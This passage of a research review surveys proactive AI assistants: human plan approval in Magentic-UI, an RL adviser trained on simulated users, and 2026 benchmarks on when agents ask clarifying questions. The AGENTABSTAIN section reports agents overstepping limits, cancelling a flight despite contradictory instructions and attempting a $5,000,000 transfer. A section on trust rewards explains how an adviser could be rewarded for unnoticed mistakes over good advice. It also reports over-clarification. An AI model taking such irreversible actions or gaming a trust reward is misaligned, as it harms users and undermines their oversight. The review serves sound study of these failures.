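Among the remedies in these experiments that didn't involve editing the plan, only checking each action as it came up clearly produced more correct results, and it did so on one errand out of six. Frequent checks can also become tiresome. The prototype in *Magentic-UI* is designed to limit them by sorting actions by whether they can be undone. It always asks before some actions, never before others such as scrolling a page, and uses a second language model to judge doubtful cases.

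Participants agreed with the principle and wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, but half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Three were annoyed at having to approve changes to the plan that they had just requested. Four asked for a third option besides approving and refusing. This would let a user say what to do instead, as the student could with the university adviser.

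In the programming study by Chen and colleagues, the version that previewed the result of a proposal did no better than the one without a preview. A preview might help people judge a proposal, but the researchers suspect that the way they displayed the changes was not ideal for checking them. The preview also made suggestions easier to accept, which could work against careful checking.

**Showing uncertainty.** None of these experiments had the assistant say how sure it was. In an earlier study cited by He and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues varied the confidence of a system's predictions and concluded that calibrating people's trust alone was not enough to improve their decisions. People also need to know something the system doesn't, or they can't do better by overruling it.

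Kaur and colleagues raise the further problem that an agent can express doubt only about things its model of the task includes. If it has misunderstood the task, it may be confident for the wrong reasons. An agent that didn't realise it was dropping one of the currency transactions would have had no doubt to report.

**Asking about one choice.** When the prototype agent looked up aquarium prices, it assumed that one user didn't live in Washington state instead of asking, though the user could have answered at once. Five of the 12 participants wanted more clarifying questions when a request left something out. One suggested that the agent ask about budget and diet when recommending restaurants. Two preferred to get several questions in a single interruption.

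It is easier to approve a ten-step plan without thinking than to answer a question like this without thinking, because the question has no plausible answer already filled in. But the study didn't measure how many mistakes such questions would prevent, and an agent can ask about an assumption only if it recognises that it is making one.

Requiring people to edit every plan would probably do more damage than leaving the choice to them, since people in the errands experiment who were free to leave a sound plan alone often made it worse. It may be safer to make people think without making them edit. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), cited by He and colleagues, found that "cognitive forcing functions", designs that push people to think before accepting a system's advice, can reduce over-reliance.

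He and colleagues propose two changes. The plan could show the agent's expected action beside each step, so that people could notice when a step needs two transactions but has only one action. Or the agent could simulate the whole plan and let the person inspect the result before anything real happens. The currency errand gives the second idea some support, because more than twice as many people distrusted the outcome as had distrusted the plan. Nobody has measured the effect of either proposal yet, and an agent can't simulate some things, such as how a colleague will respond to an email.

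### Short sessions and older models

Newer models have replaced GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A more capable agent should produce fewer flawed plans, but this doesn't necessarily make human review more useful. Suppose reviewers repair 10% of flawed plans and spoil 10% of sound ones. When people could edit only the plan, the improvement on the currency errand and the average loss on the three sound plans were close to these rates. If half the plans are flawed, reviewers will on average repair as many as they spoil. If only five in 100 are flawed, they will on average repair half a plan and spoil nine or ten.

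Those rates might not hold for a better agent. People may stop editing plans that are almost always right, which would reduce the damage their edits do but also leave them less likely to notice a rare mistake. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to find. An experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo can't show which of these effects would be largest.

The sessions were also short. Students spent 40 minutes programming with Chen's assistants, and the participants in *Magentic-UI* had an hour to learn the system and use it. Over several months, people might learn where an assistant tends to fail and check those places first, or they might equally get tired of giving approval and stop reading what they approve.

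Three of the five experiments recruited only students or researchers, and half of the people who tried the prototype web agent had used a similar agent in the previous month. The online participants in the errand experiment were a broader group, but a missed currency transaction cost them only a few pence. People might check more carefully when their own savings are at stake, especially if they can't reverse the payment.

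The study by He and colleagues was the only one to record both whether the agent was wrong and whether people trusted it. The other experiments measured how much people finished, how disruptive or steerable they found the assistant, and which version they preferred. An assistant can do better on one of these measures and worse on another, as the persistent programming assistant did. A direct test of proactive dialogue would plant known errors among an assistant's proposals and randomly assign people to assistants that wait, notify, suggest or intervene. It would count the errors that went uncorrected and the good proposals that people spoiled.

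## Training a proactive assistant on simulated users

Experiments with people can compare only a few versions of an assistant. If an assistant chooses among the four proactive acts at each of 12 steps, there are more than 16 million possible sequences, far too many to test on volunteers. In *Improving Proactive Dialog Agents Using Socially-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Kraus, Wagner and colleagues (2023) therefore trained an assistant on simulated users, programs that imitate how people respond. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually favours the actions that bring the most reward. The assistant learns a policy, a rule for which act to use in which situation.

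### The company game

The simulated users imitate 308 people recruited online in Germany. *ProDial* (Kraus, Wagner and Minker, 2022) describes the game these people played and the dialogues collected from it. Each player ran an electric-car company and made 12 decisions, such as choosing a manager, a bank and a research direction. Every decision had three to five options, worth 0 to 40 points depending on how well they fitted the player's earlier choices.

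The adviser was shown as a picture of the robot NAO. Players could ask it for advice at any of the 12 steps, and on average they did so at about five. It could also speak first, 20 seconds into a step, with a Notification, a Suggestion or an Intervention. The program randomly picked the step and which of these acts to use, but the adviser spoke first at no more than one step in every three. It justified the option it favoured by citing the player's earlier decisions, such as their choice of manager and bank.

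After every third step, players saw their score and rated the adviser from 1 to 5 on trust, competence, reliability and predictability. The researchers attached each rating to all three preceding steps, which gave 3,696 labelled steps from about 1,230 rounds of rating. If the adviser waited to be asked for two steps and then intervened at the third, all three steps received the same rating. This blurs any difference between the acts, and Kraus and colleagues found no significant effect of the act on trust (p = 0.40). Trust was rated below neutral for 11% of the steps, even though the adviser was never wrong.

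### Predicting trust

A simulated user can't fill in a questionnaire, so the researchers needed a program to estimate how a person would have answered. They trained a support vector machine, the method LookOut used to classify email. Its inputs include the player's age, personality and general willingness to trust technology, the adviser's latest act, the points scored and the time taken. It outputs a whole number from 1 to 5 that combines the four ratings.

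Kraus tested the predictor once on steps held back at random from all the games. In another test he held back whole games, so that the predictor was tested on people who were not in its training data.

| Measure | Shuffled steps | Unseen games | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.533 | 0.415 | 0.2 |
| Kappa | 0.363 | 0.224 | 0 |
| Within one point of the true rating | 89.5% | 86.7% | not reported |

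For each rating level, F1 combines how often the predictor is right when it predicts that level with what share of the true cases it finds. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and counts near misses as partial agreement. A perfect predictor would score 1 on both.

The 2023 paper gives only the results for shuffled steps. Kraus considers the test on unseen games too pessimistic, because there were few games to learn from and the extreme ratings were rare. But shuffling makes the task easier, because it puts steps from one person's game, often with the same copied rating, into both the training and the test data. The results for unseen games are a better guide to how the predictor would do with a new user.

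Coming within one point nine times out of ten is also only about as accurate as always answering "4" would be on the collected games, where 89% of the trust ratings were 3, 4 or 5.

### How the simulated users behave

The simulator randomly assigns each user an age, gender, personality, level of management experience, willingness to trust technology and liking for it. The last three traits affect how the user plays. The simulator reduces each to high or low, which makes eight types of player.

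At every step, the simulator looks up what real players of that type did at that point in the game when the adviser used the same act. It samples from those records to determine whether the user asks for help or a suggestion, how long the step takes, how hard it seems and how many points it earns. If it finds fewer than ten matching cases, it uses the figures for players of all types instead.

This fallback must apply often, because the adviser spoke first at only 1,173 steps, spread over 288 combinations of player type, step and act, an average of about four each. Most simulated users, whatever their type, therefore probably behave like an average player when the adviser takes the initiative.

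Kraus used the Kullback-Leibler distance to measure how much the simulated behaviour differed from that of the real players. This distance is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

| Behaviour | Distance from real players |
|---|---|
| Asking for help with the game | 0.031 |
| Asking for a suggestion | 0.082 |
| Perceived difficulty | 0.149 |
| Time taken | 0.244 |
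| Points scored | 0.354 |
| Average | 0.172 |

The measure has no upper limit, so the average of 0.172 is hard to judge without a baseline. Kraus and colleagues call it realistic because they take 1 to mean completely different. The simulator is least accurate for points and time, the two kinds of behaviour that the assistant's reward depends on. The researchers also compared the simulator with the same games they had built it from, so the result doesn't show how well it would match new players.

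### Rewarding trust, points and speed

Before each step, the assistant receives a description of the situation, called the state. It consists of the step number, the number of options, and the estimated trust, points and time from the previous step. The assistant then picks one of the four acts, the simulated user responds, and the assistant gets a reward with three parts:

| Part of the reward | Result of the step | Value |
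|---|---|---|
| Trust | Estimated at 5, 4, 3, 2 or 1 | 20, 10, 0, −10 or −20 |
| Points | Above average, average, below average or lowest possible | 15, 10, 5 or 0 |
| Time | Average or faster; slower than average | 10; 0 |

Suppose a player called Alice has to choose a research direction and the assistant uses Notification. She accepts the offer and picks the best option, which adds 15 points to the reward because it earns more than the average. The conversation makes the step slower than average, which adds nothing, and the predictor estimates her trust at 4, which adds 10, for a total of 25. An Intervention could get the same 15 points for the option and 10 for avoiding the delay, which makes 25 before trust is counted. The total would still be 25 if it left her trust at 3, but 15 if her trust fell to 2. A one-point drop in trust therefore lowers the reward by as much as a slow step.

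An act that brings a high reward now may reduce later rewards, so the assistant uses Q-values to take later steps into account. The Q-value of an act is the total reward the assistant can expect over the rest of the game if it uses that act now and chooses well afterwards, with each later step counting 1% less than the one before. If the assistant expects 200 from the next step onwards, Notification's immediate reward of 25 gives it a value of 25 + 0.99 × 200 = 223. If the assistant's earlier estimate was 210, training moves it towards 223.

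There were about 90,000 possible states, too many for the assistant to practise each one often enough to fill in a table of Q-values, so the researchers used a deep Q-network. This neural network estimates the values and can apply what it has learned in one state to similar ones. At first the assistant chose acts at random to explore. Over the first 15% of training it shifted to choosing the act with the highest estimated value, though it still chose at random a tenth of the time. It played 25,000 simulated games, about 80 times as many as the real players provided.

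### What the assistant learned

The researchers compared the learned policy with four policies that each used only one act and with a rule-based policy. The rule-based policy used 15 rules to choose an act based on the number of options and the last trust estimate. Kraus tried 100 of the over one billion possible rule sets at random and kept the one that produced the highest trust with acceptable points and speed.

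Each policy played 500 games with the same set of simulated users. Task efficiency is points per second, and cooperation is task efficiency multiplied by trust.

| Policy | Cooperation | Trust | Task efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 1.14 | 3.10 | 0.359 |
| Rule-based | 1.05 | 3.14 | 0.318 |
| Intervention | 0.97 | 2.46 | 0.389 |
| None | 0.96 | 3.18 | 0.292 |
| Suggestion | 0.92 | 2.97 | 0.302 |
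| Notification | 0.91 | 3.01 | 0.296 |

The learned policy scored significantly higher on cooperation than every other policy (p < 0.05). On trust, it scored significantly higher than Suggestion (p = 0.002) and Intervention (p < 0.001) but did not differ significantly from None, Notification or the rule-based policy. It also earned significantly more points and was significantly faster than all the others except Intervention, which earned significantly more points than the learned policy but did not differ significantly from it in speed (p = 0.113).

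The learned policy used Notification at 38% of steps, Intervention at 25%, None at 23% and Suggestion at 14%. It mostly chose None or Suggestion when there were three options, but with four or five it used Notification about half the time and Intervention more than a third of the time. When the last trust estimate was 2, it used Notification 64% of the time. At an estimate of 4 it used Intervention most often, and at 5 it usually chose None.

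Kraus compares this to a human assistant who does more as the other person's trust grows but won't risk a very good relationship. A simpler explanation is that the network may have learned which act earned the most reward at each decision in this particular game, since the 12 decisions always came in the same order and the state included the step number. The pattern after a rating of 5 is also based on only 126 of 6,000 steps.

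### How much the comparison proves

The learned policy could be expected to do at least as well as a policy that always uses the same act. It can choose any act at any step, including the same one every time, so successful training should produce a policy that is at least as good by its own reward. The cooperation score is built from the same trust, points and time as that reward.

The score also depends on the arbitrary scale used for trust. If trust ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, Intervention would drop from third place to last, although the learned policy would stay first. The rewards are also a choice, and Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might give better results. Rewarding trust less and points more would presumably produce an assistant that intervened more.

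A more serious problem is that the trust predictor appears to have supplied both the reward in training and the trust scores in the evaluation. The accounts of the simulator mention no other source of trust scores. If the predictor overestimates how much people will trust Notifications at a certain step, the assistant will learn to use them there, and the evaluation will count the mistake as a success. A separate predictor, trained on data from other players, would have made the evaluation fairer.

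The predictor also had to score situations unlike any in its training data. No real player saw the adviser take the initiative at more than four steps, but the learned policy did so at about nine of the 12, and the Intervention policy at all of them. Real players gave an average trust rating of about 3.5, higher than the score of any simulated policy. Part of this gap may arise because the predictor estimates a combination of four ratings and its training gave extra weight to rare ones, but the gap is another reason not to read the scores as forecasts of what people would say. The p-values apply only within the simulation, so they don't make the scores more reliable as forecasts.

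Finally, losing trust doesn't change how simulated users behave. Their behaviour depends on their type, the step and the adviser's act, so a user whose estimated trust has fallen to 1 carries on as before. Real users may ignore such an assistant or switch it off, as they did with Clippit. In *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise many simulators for not explicitly modelling how a user's thinking develops during a conversation. Their simulator tracks what the user thinks and feels, and its replies depend on both that state and the assistant's exact words. In the company game, wording has no effect because the assistant chooses only the type of act.

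### Whether trust is the right thing to reward

Kraus reports that an assistant rewarded only for trust learned always to use None, which had the highest trust score but earned the fewest points. Intervention earned the most points but the least trust, even though it always picked the best option. In this simulation, trust was a poor guide to whether the assistant was helping, so adding points and speed to the reward was a sensible correction.

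The correction works only because the adviser is always right. An Intervention in this game can annoy the player but can't be a wrong action, the kind of failure proactive dialogue is mainly supposed to prevent. The assistant therefore never had to learn to hold back when it might be mistaken.

With an adviser that made mistakes, the same reward could encourage the wrong behaviour by scoring an unnoticed mistake above good advice. If the assistant intervenes quickly and picks the worst option, but the player doesn't notice and their trust stays at 4, the reward is 20 (10 for trust, 0 for points and 10 for speed). If it makes a correct Suggestion that the player accepts but finds irritating, so that the step is slow and trust falls to 2, the reward is 5 (−10 for trust, 15 for points and 0 for speed).

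People do miss such mistakes. In the errands experiment by He and colleagues, participants trusted flawed plans as often as sound ones, so a reward for trust would have been the same for both. Trust can also fail to rise when an assistant improves. *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2024) tested an adaptive dialogue agent with real users. On harder goals, the agent succeeded in 58% of dialogues, against 25% for a system that answered from a list of frequently asked questions and 23% for one with a hand-written policy, but its ratings for trust and reliability were not significantly higher. The paper suggests this was partly because users didn't know the subject well enough to tell whether an answer was correct.

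A better target would be appropriate trust. If the adviser's proposals included known errors, designers could reward the assistant when the user accepts a good proposal or rejects a bad one. The assistant would then earn no reward for persuading people to accept a mistake, and could earn some by mentioning facts that help them spot one. *ProDial* suggests adding errors to the game to see whether proactive behaviour can make up for an adviser's poor performance. Adding them would require new games with real players, because the existing ones contain no bad advice for a simulator to learn from.

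### Checking the policy with people

Kraus and colleagues wrote that the learned policy still needed testing with real users and planned a study to do so, but none appears to have been published. They argue that the simulation agrees with earlier experiments, in which people trusted an assistant more when it was more reactive, but it agrees only partly. Intervention did badly in the simulation, as it did with NAO and the household robot Kurt. But people planning the nesting box rated Notification as more competent and reliable than None, whereas None has the highest trust score in the simulation.

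People may also not like an assistant that keeps changing its behaviour to suit them. Edwards, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Perceptions of Static and Adaptive Proactive Speech Agents*, found that people judged an adaptive agent to be a poorer dialogue partner than one that always behaved the same way. People could react the same way to the learned policy, since it might offer help at one step and take over the decision at the next.

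*Grounded in Reality* (2025) trains an assistant without simulated users. It uses records of conversations led by human experts to teach the assistant which question to ask next and when it has asked enough. The responses in these records come from real people, but the records can't show how those people would have responded to different questions.

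## Tests of when language-model agents should ask

Unlike the adviser in the company game, who always knew the right answer, language-model agents often don't know it because people leave information out of their requests. An agent that guesses what is missing may do the wrong thing. In 2026, several groups tested whether agents notice missing information, ask about it in time and do better once they have an answer.

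In most of the tests, researchers take a task with a known correct result and delete part of the instruction. The agent can question a simulated user who has the full instruction. The researchers then compare the agent's results with those of an agent that can't ask and one that had the full instruction from the start. Dong and colleagues, for example, cut shopping requests such as "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" down to "buy a t-shirt". The agent can buy any T-shirt it finds, or ask about size, colour and brand.

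Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, measured how much such deletions reduce an agent's success rate. They had GPT-5 write three shortened versions of each of 500 real reports of software problems, and gave 700 of these versions to a coding agent built on the open model Seed OSS 36B. The agent fixed 43.8% of the problems with the full reports and 23.7% with the shortened ones. Good questions could therefore recover about 20 percentage points.

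### Confidence, information and value

When an agent notices that a request leaves something out, it needs a rule for deciding whether to ask, and the common rules can lead to different decisions about the same request. Suppose a user asks for a black T-shirt. Based on past orders, the agent estimates a 0.6 probability that they want a medium and a 0.4 probability that they want a large. It has no idea which of four fabrics they would like. The right size is worth 1 and the wrong size 0, the right fabric adds 0.04, and each question subtracts 0.1.

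With a **confidence threshold**, the agent keeps asking questions until it is, say, 90% sure of its best option. **Information gain** is how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty, measured in bits, where learning the result of a fair coin toss gains one bit. **Value of information** measures only how much an answer is expected to improve the purchase.

| Rule | Question about size | Question about fabric | What the agent does |
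|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold of 90% | Confidence rises from 15% to 25% | Confidence then rises to 100% | Asks both |
| Information gain | 0.97 bits | 2 bits | Asks about fabric first |
| Value of information | Gains 0.4, costs 0.1 | Gains 0.03, costs 0.1 | Asks about size only |

The threshold leads the agent to ask about fabric even though the user hardly cares about it. Ranking questions by information gain puts the fabric question first, because four equally likely answers leave more uncertainty than two.

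A threshold can also stop the agent from asking when it should. If the agent is 95% sure that the user wants a medium shirt, it will buy one without asking. That is sensible if the user can return the shirt, because asking about size would gain only 0.05. If the shirt is custom-printed and a wrong size is worth −3, asking would gain 0.2, so the agent should ask. A designer could set a different threshold for each kind of purchase, but Dong and colleagues wanted to avoid that tuning.

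They illustrate the difference with two guessing tasks. A correct animal scores 1, a correct diagnosis scores 10, and each question subtracts 0.05. After eight questions about the animal, the value-of-information agent was 55% sure of "alpaca", which was right, and it stopped because the value of another question was no more than 0.05. An agent with a 90% threshold would have continued to question 17 and given the same answer. After nine questions about the patient, the value-of-information agent was 90% sure of irritable bowel syndrome, which was wrong. An agent with the threshold would have stopped there, but the value of another question was still 0.70, so the value-of-information agent continued to question 13 and correctly diagnosed constipation.

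### Value of information in four domains

In the full experiments, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed animals, diagnosed patients, chose flights and shopped online. The method needs no training, because the model makes all the estimates itself.

Dong and colleagues compared this with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model ask when unsure, and using confidence thresholds. The table gives the results with a penalty of 0.05 per question. The first row for each model appears to combine ten animal games with one diagnosis, since that combination reproduces the published scores.

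| Task | Model | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and diagnosis | GPT-4.1 | 9.07 | 8.30 (always ten questions) |
| Flights | GPT-4.1 | 0.25 | 0.22 (always two questions) |
| Shopping | GPT-4.1 | 0.52 | 0.54 (no questions) |
| Animals and diagnosis | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.05 | 3.79 (when the model felt unsure) |
| Flights | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.23 | 0.21 (when the model felt unsure) |
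| Shopping | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 0.51 (70% threshold) |

The paper reports that value of information matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, by up to 1.36 points. But its tables show at least five shortfalls, three of them small. The other two came when Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed animals and diagnoses with a high penalty for each question. With a penalty of 0.10 per question, value of information scored 1.38, while a threshold scored 2.28. With a penalty of 0.20, value of information scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0.

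An agent that asks only when it expects to gain should not lose much by asking, so the model most likely overestimated how informative the answers would be. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less accurate for diagnoses.

The comparison still favours the method, because the best alternative changed from task to task and nobody would know in advance which one to use. But someone has to set the penalty for asking a question, as the researchers did in these experiments.

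All three rules also depend on the model reporting its own uncertainty, and a single confidence figure can mix two kinds of doubt. An agent may be unsure which of many similar shirts to pick, or unsure what the user wants. Asking the user directly helps only with the second. To separate the two, Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the model rate both its confidence in its next action and how incomplete it thinks the request is at every step. If the incompleteness rating reaches a threshold, the agent asks. This works through an ordinary prompt, so developers can use it with commercial models whose internal workings they can't see.

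Matsnev tested the idea with five models on shopping and simulated household tasks, half of which lacked a necessary detail. The measure was F1, which here combines the share of the agent's clarification requests that were necessary with the share of incomplete tasks in which it asked. On the household tasks, the average F1 was 73% higher than with a single confidence figure, and 36% higher than when the agent could also look back at its earlier confidence figures. For comparison, an agent that asked in every task would score 0.67, because half its questions would be necessary and it would miss no incomplete tasks. F1 also doesn't show whether the answers helped the agent finish the task.

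### When the answer arrives

The T-shirt agent can ask before it does anything, but an agent on a long task may find out that it lacks information only after dozens of actions, when an answer may come too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before finding out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters.

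They measured the effect of timing by not letting the agent decide when to ask. In 84 tasks that each lacked a detail, a message from the user supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the same model needed with full instructions. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. A missing goal means the agent doesn't know exactly what to produce, and a missing input means it doesn't know which data to use.

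| Missing detail | Full instruction | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tool-use tasks | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, short tool-use tasks | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, code repair | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, code repair | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

On the tool-use tasks, learning the goal early restored almost all the lost success, but learning it after 70% of the work did not help. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to the number of actions that depend on each kind of detail. The goal affects every step from the first, whereas a data source affects only the steps that use it, and the agent can sometimes find it by searching.

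They conclude that input details keep their value until about halfway through a task. The tool-use results support this only weakly, because agents given the detail at 30% or 50% did better than agents that never got it by about one case in 28. They also say that supplying any detail after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. This fits some of the tool-use results but not code repair, where learning the goal at 90% still raised success from 46% to 71%. Some of the repair tasks needed only one action, so all five times for supplying a detail fell at the same point, which would make timing appear to matter less.

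A third set of tasks, in a simulated company, was too hard to show much about timing. Even with full instructions, the models succeeded in at most 29% of cases, whichever kind of detail was withheld in other runs. Results from different models agreed most closely on these tasks, and Gulati and colleagues take this as evidence that timing effects depend on the task and not the model. But they compared success on each task, so the results may have agreed only because the same tasks were hard for every model.

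The company tasks were more useful for a separate test that let the agents decide whether to ask. Three models each ran 100 sessions with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, on average after 43% of its actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On the short tool-use tasks, asking at either of those points would usually have been too late if the goal was missing.

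### Questions that people can answer

Asking at the right time helps little if the question is poor. Vijayvargiya and colleagues sorted the information missing from software reports into six categories and estimated how much each contributed to a successful repair. They used Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit for a joint result among the factors that produced it. Error messages and similar evidence of the failure scored highest, at 0.183. Details of how to implement the fix scored 0.098, and a description of the correct behaviour scored 0.057. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is tentative.

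The paper also argues that the details people most often omit aren't the ones that matter most. In the text, 65% of the incomplete reports lacked a description of the correct behaviour and 33% lacked error information, but the table reverses these percentages. If the table is right, people most often omit error information, which is what the agent needs most.

A question about an important detail is useless if the user doesn't know the answer. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see, copy or run, such as an error message or a version number. Most users couldn't answer a question like "What is the middleware execution order?"

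They used these findings to train CLARITI, a small model that writes all its questions before the coding agent starts work. It first learned from 3,000 examples and then practised by reinforcement learning. Rewarding it for successful repairs would have meant running the coding agent to the end for every set of questions, which was too slow. Instead, the reward was the average of four scores:

- how few questions asked for something the report already said
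- how few were generic or repeated one another
- how many were answerable
- how important the missing information was, using the Shapley results

A set of questions that failed one stage received no credit for the later ones. The order matters because otherwise a model could score well on answerability by asking for facts already in the report.

The researchers tested the result on 250 shortened reports. GPT-5, with access to the full report, played the user.

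| Source of the questions | Problems fixed | Questions per report | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 | |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 0.339 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 0.369 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 0.373 |
| Full report, no questions | 41.6% | 0 | |

CLARITI recovered three quarters of the success lost by shortening the reports. It succeeded on only three more of the 250 reports than GPT-5, so its main advantage is that it asked 41% fewer questions. For a report about unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots, an example that reproduced the fault and the software versions. GPT-5 asked four longer questions, including whether the spaces were explicit or came from "TeX glue", part of the typesetting program's internal layout. In another case, CLARITI asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions.

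Training without the answerability score cut the repair rate to 24.4%, barely above the rate with no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its context with useless text. That can't be the whole explanation, because this version's questions scored about the same on answerability as GPT-5 nano's (0.341 against 0.339), yet GPT-5 nano's led to repairs in 29.6% of cases.

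### Rewarding information gain

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a question-writer with a reward that needs no list of important categories. The question-writer works beside an agent that handles customer requests in a simulated shop or airline, and decides whether to ask the customer something whenever one of the agent's tools returns a result.

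During training, the researchers know the customer's true goal. They measure the probability the model assigns to a written statement of that goal before and after the question and answer. The reward is the increase in the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the statement's tokens (words or word fragments). If the average probability per token doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is about 0.69. Asking nothing earns 0, and a misleading exchange earns a negative reward.

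This reward is given for gaining information, regardless of its value to the customer. In the T-shirt example, it would favour the question about fabric if fabric were part of the stated goal. It also has no penalty for taking up the customer's time.

Deng and colleagues trained the question-writer with a strict simulated customer that gives information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. If the customer had answered any question by revealing its whole goal, the question-writer would have earned full marks for asking "Can you tell me more?"

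The question-writer started as a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and was trained only on shop tasks. Without it, the agent succeeded in 15.4% of tasks on average. Before training, it wrote questions 4.2 times per task, and the agent's success rate was 14.9%. After training, it wrote questions 1.3 times per task, and the success rate rose to 17.8%. The test had only 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, so the gain is about two tasks in each set. The paper reports an average improvement of 3.7% across five agents, with 0.3 extra steps per task.

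The researchers also tried rewarding questions based on how another model rated them. This helped just as much on the shop tasks but lowered success on the unfamiliar airline tasks from 14.3% to 8.0%. Questions that a model rates highly may not help the agent.

### Too little or too much

A test that measures both needless and missing caution must include tasks that the agent should carry out without asking. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is complete, and the agent should carry it out. The other differs by a single detail that gives the agent a reason to hold back, such as a missing parameter, conflicting instructions or a broken tool. The agent passes this second task if it refuses or asks for clarification without taking the critical action. It must pass both tasks to get credit for the pair, so an agent that always acts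 or always holds back scores zero.

The 17 models passed 80.6% of the tasks in which they should act and 59.1% of those in which they shouldn't. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. No model got more than 53.3% when the problem was an ambiguous request. Models held back no more often when an action, such as sending an email, would change something than when they only had to write a report.

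In tasks where the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of failures occurred after a tool had returned the warning sign. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other, which was too late for the user to reconsider the cancellation. Three models tried to send a $5,000,000 bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

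These results suggest that agents ask too little, but other studies suggest that they ask too much. The difference seems to come mainly from the models' instructions. Models asked rarely or late when they were working on a task and asking was optional, as in the simulated company. They wrote too many questions when writing questions was their job, as GPT-5 did for software reports and the untrained Qwen model did for customers.

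When Dong and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to ask questions until it was ready to answer, it asked too many when guessing an animal (17.8 on average) and too few when diagnosing a patient (6.3). When it used value of information to decide whether to ask, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, the averages changed to 11.5 and 8.0. It guessed more animals correctly, and its success at diagnosis rose from 53% to 78%.

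Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier" because it asked questions in 52% of its sessions. But every session had something missing, so it also asked nothing in almost half of the sessions where it might have needed to. Its success rate is better evidence against its questions. It succeeded in only 3% of sessions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked less and succeeded in 11%, though other differences between the models could explain that gap.

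Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem, and figures from Liu and colleagues show uneven progress across OpenAI's models. The last column counts only pairs in which the model managed the complete task, so it measures restraint separately from general ability.

| Model | Pairs right | Held back when it should |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 40.9% |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.6% | 53.2% |
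| GPT-5.2 | 42.9% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 59.8% |

GPT-5.5 got the most pairs right, but GPT-5 showed more restraint. The paper reports that restraint improved more steadily in the Claude and Gemini models. But the models tested were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro, so the newer models in each family were also larger. Each model tried each task only once, and the results don't cover models later than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

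### Several agents and one person

In all these tests, the user deals with only one agent. When someone runs several agents at once, a question from one delays the answers to the others. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, worked out how the agents should share that person's attention.

In their model, each agent can do some of its work straight away but needs one missing detail to finish. In each period it can work, search old records for the detail or wait. It can also send the person a question and carry on before the answer arrives. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Delays, searches, questions and answers each carry a penalty, and the aim is to finish every task with the lowest total penalty.

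An agent with other work to do may need to ask sooner than one without. Suppose a period's delay, a notification and an answer each carry a penalty of 1, and a search carries a penalty of 0.1. The person is available half the time, and there is an even chance that the records contain the detail the agent needs. An agent with no other work should search first, because it would otherwise sit idle. An agent with one piece of work left should ask at once, since it can do that work while the person answers. Asking first raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75% but still gives the lower expected penalty, so the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of its performance.

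The best order for answering questions also depends on which other tasks need answers. In one example, the person is always available. Task A is urgent, and a search of the records has a 75% chance of finding the detail it needs. Task B is less urgent, and its search has a 10% chance. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A's question first. If a third task, C, can get its detail only from the person, they should answer B's question first while the search for A runs. That search will probably succeed, which frees the person to answer C's question. A system that gives each question a fixed score based only on its own task cannot get both cases right.

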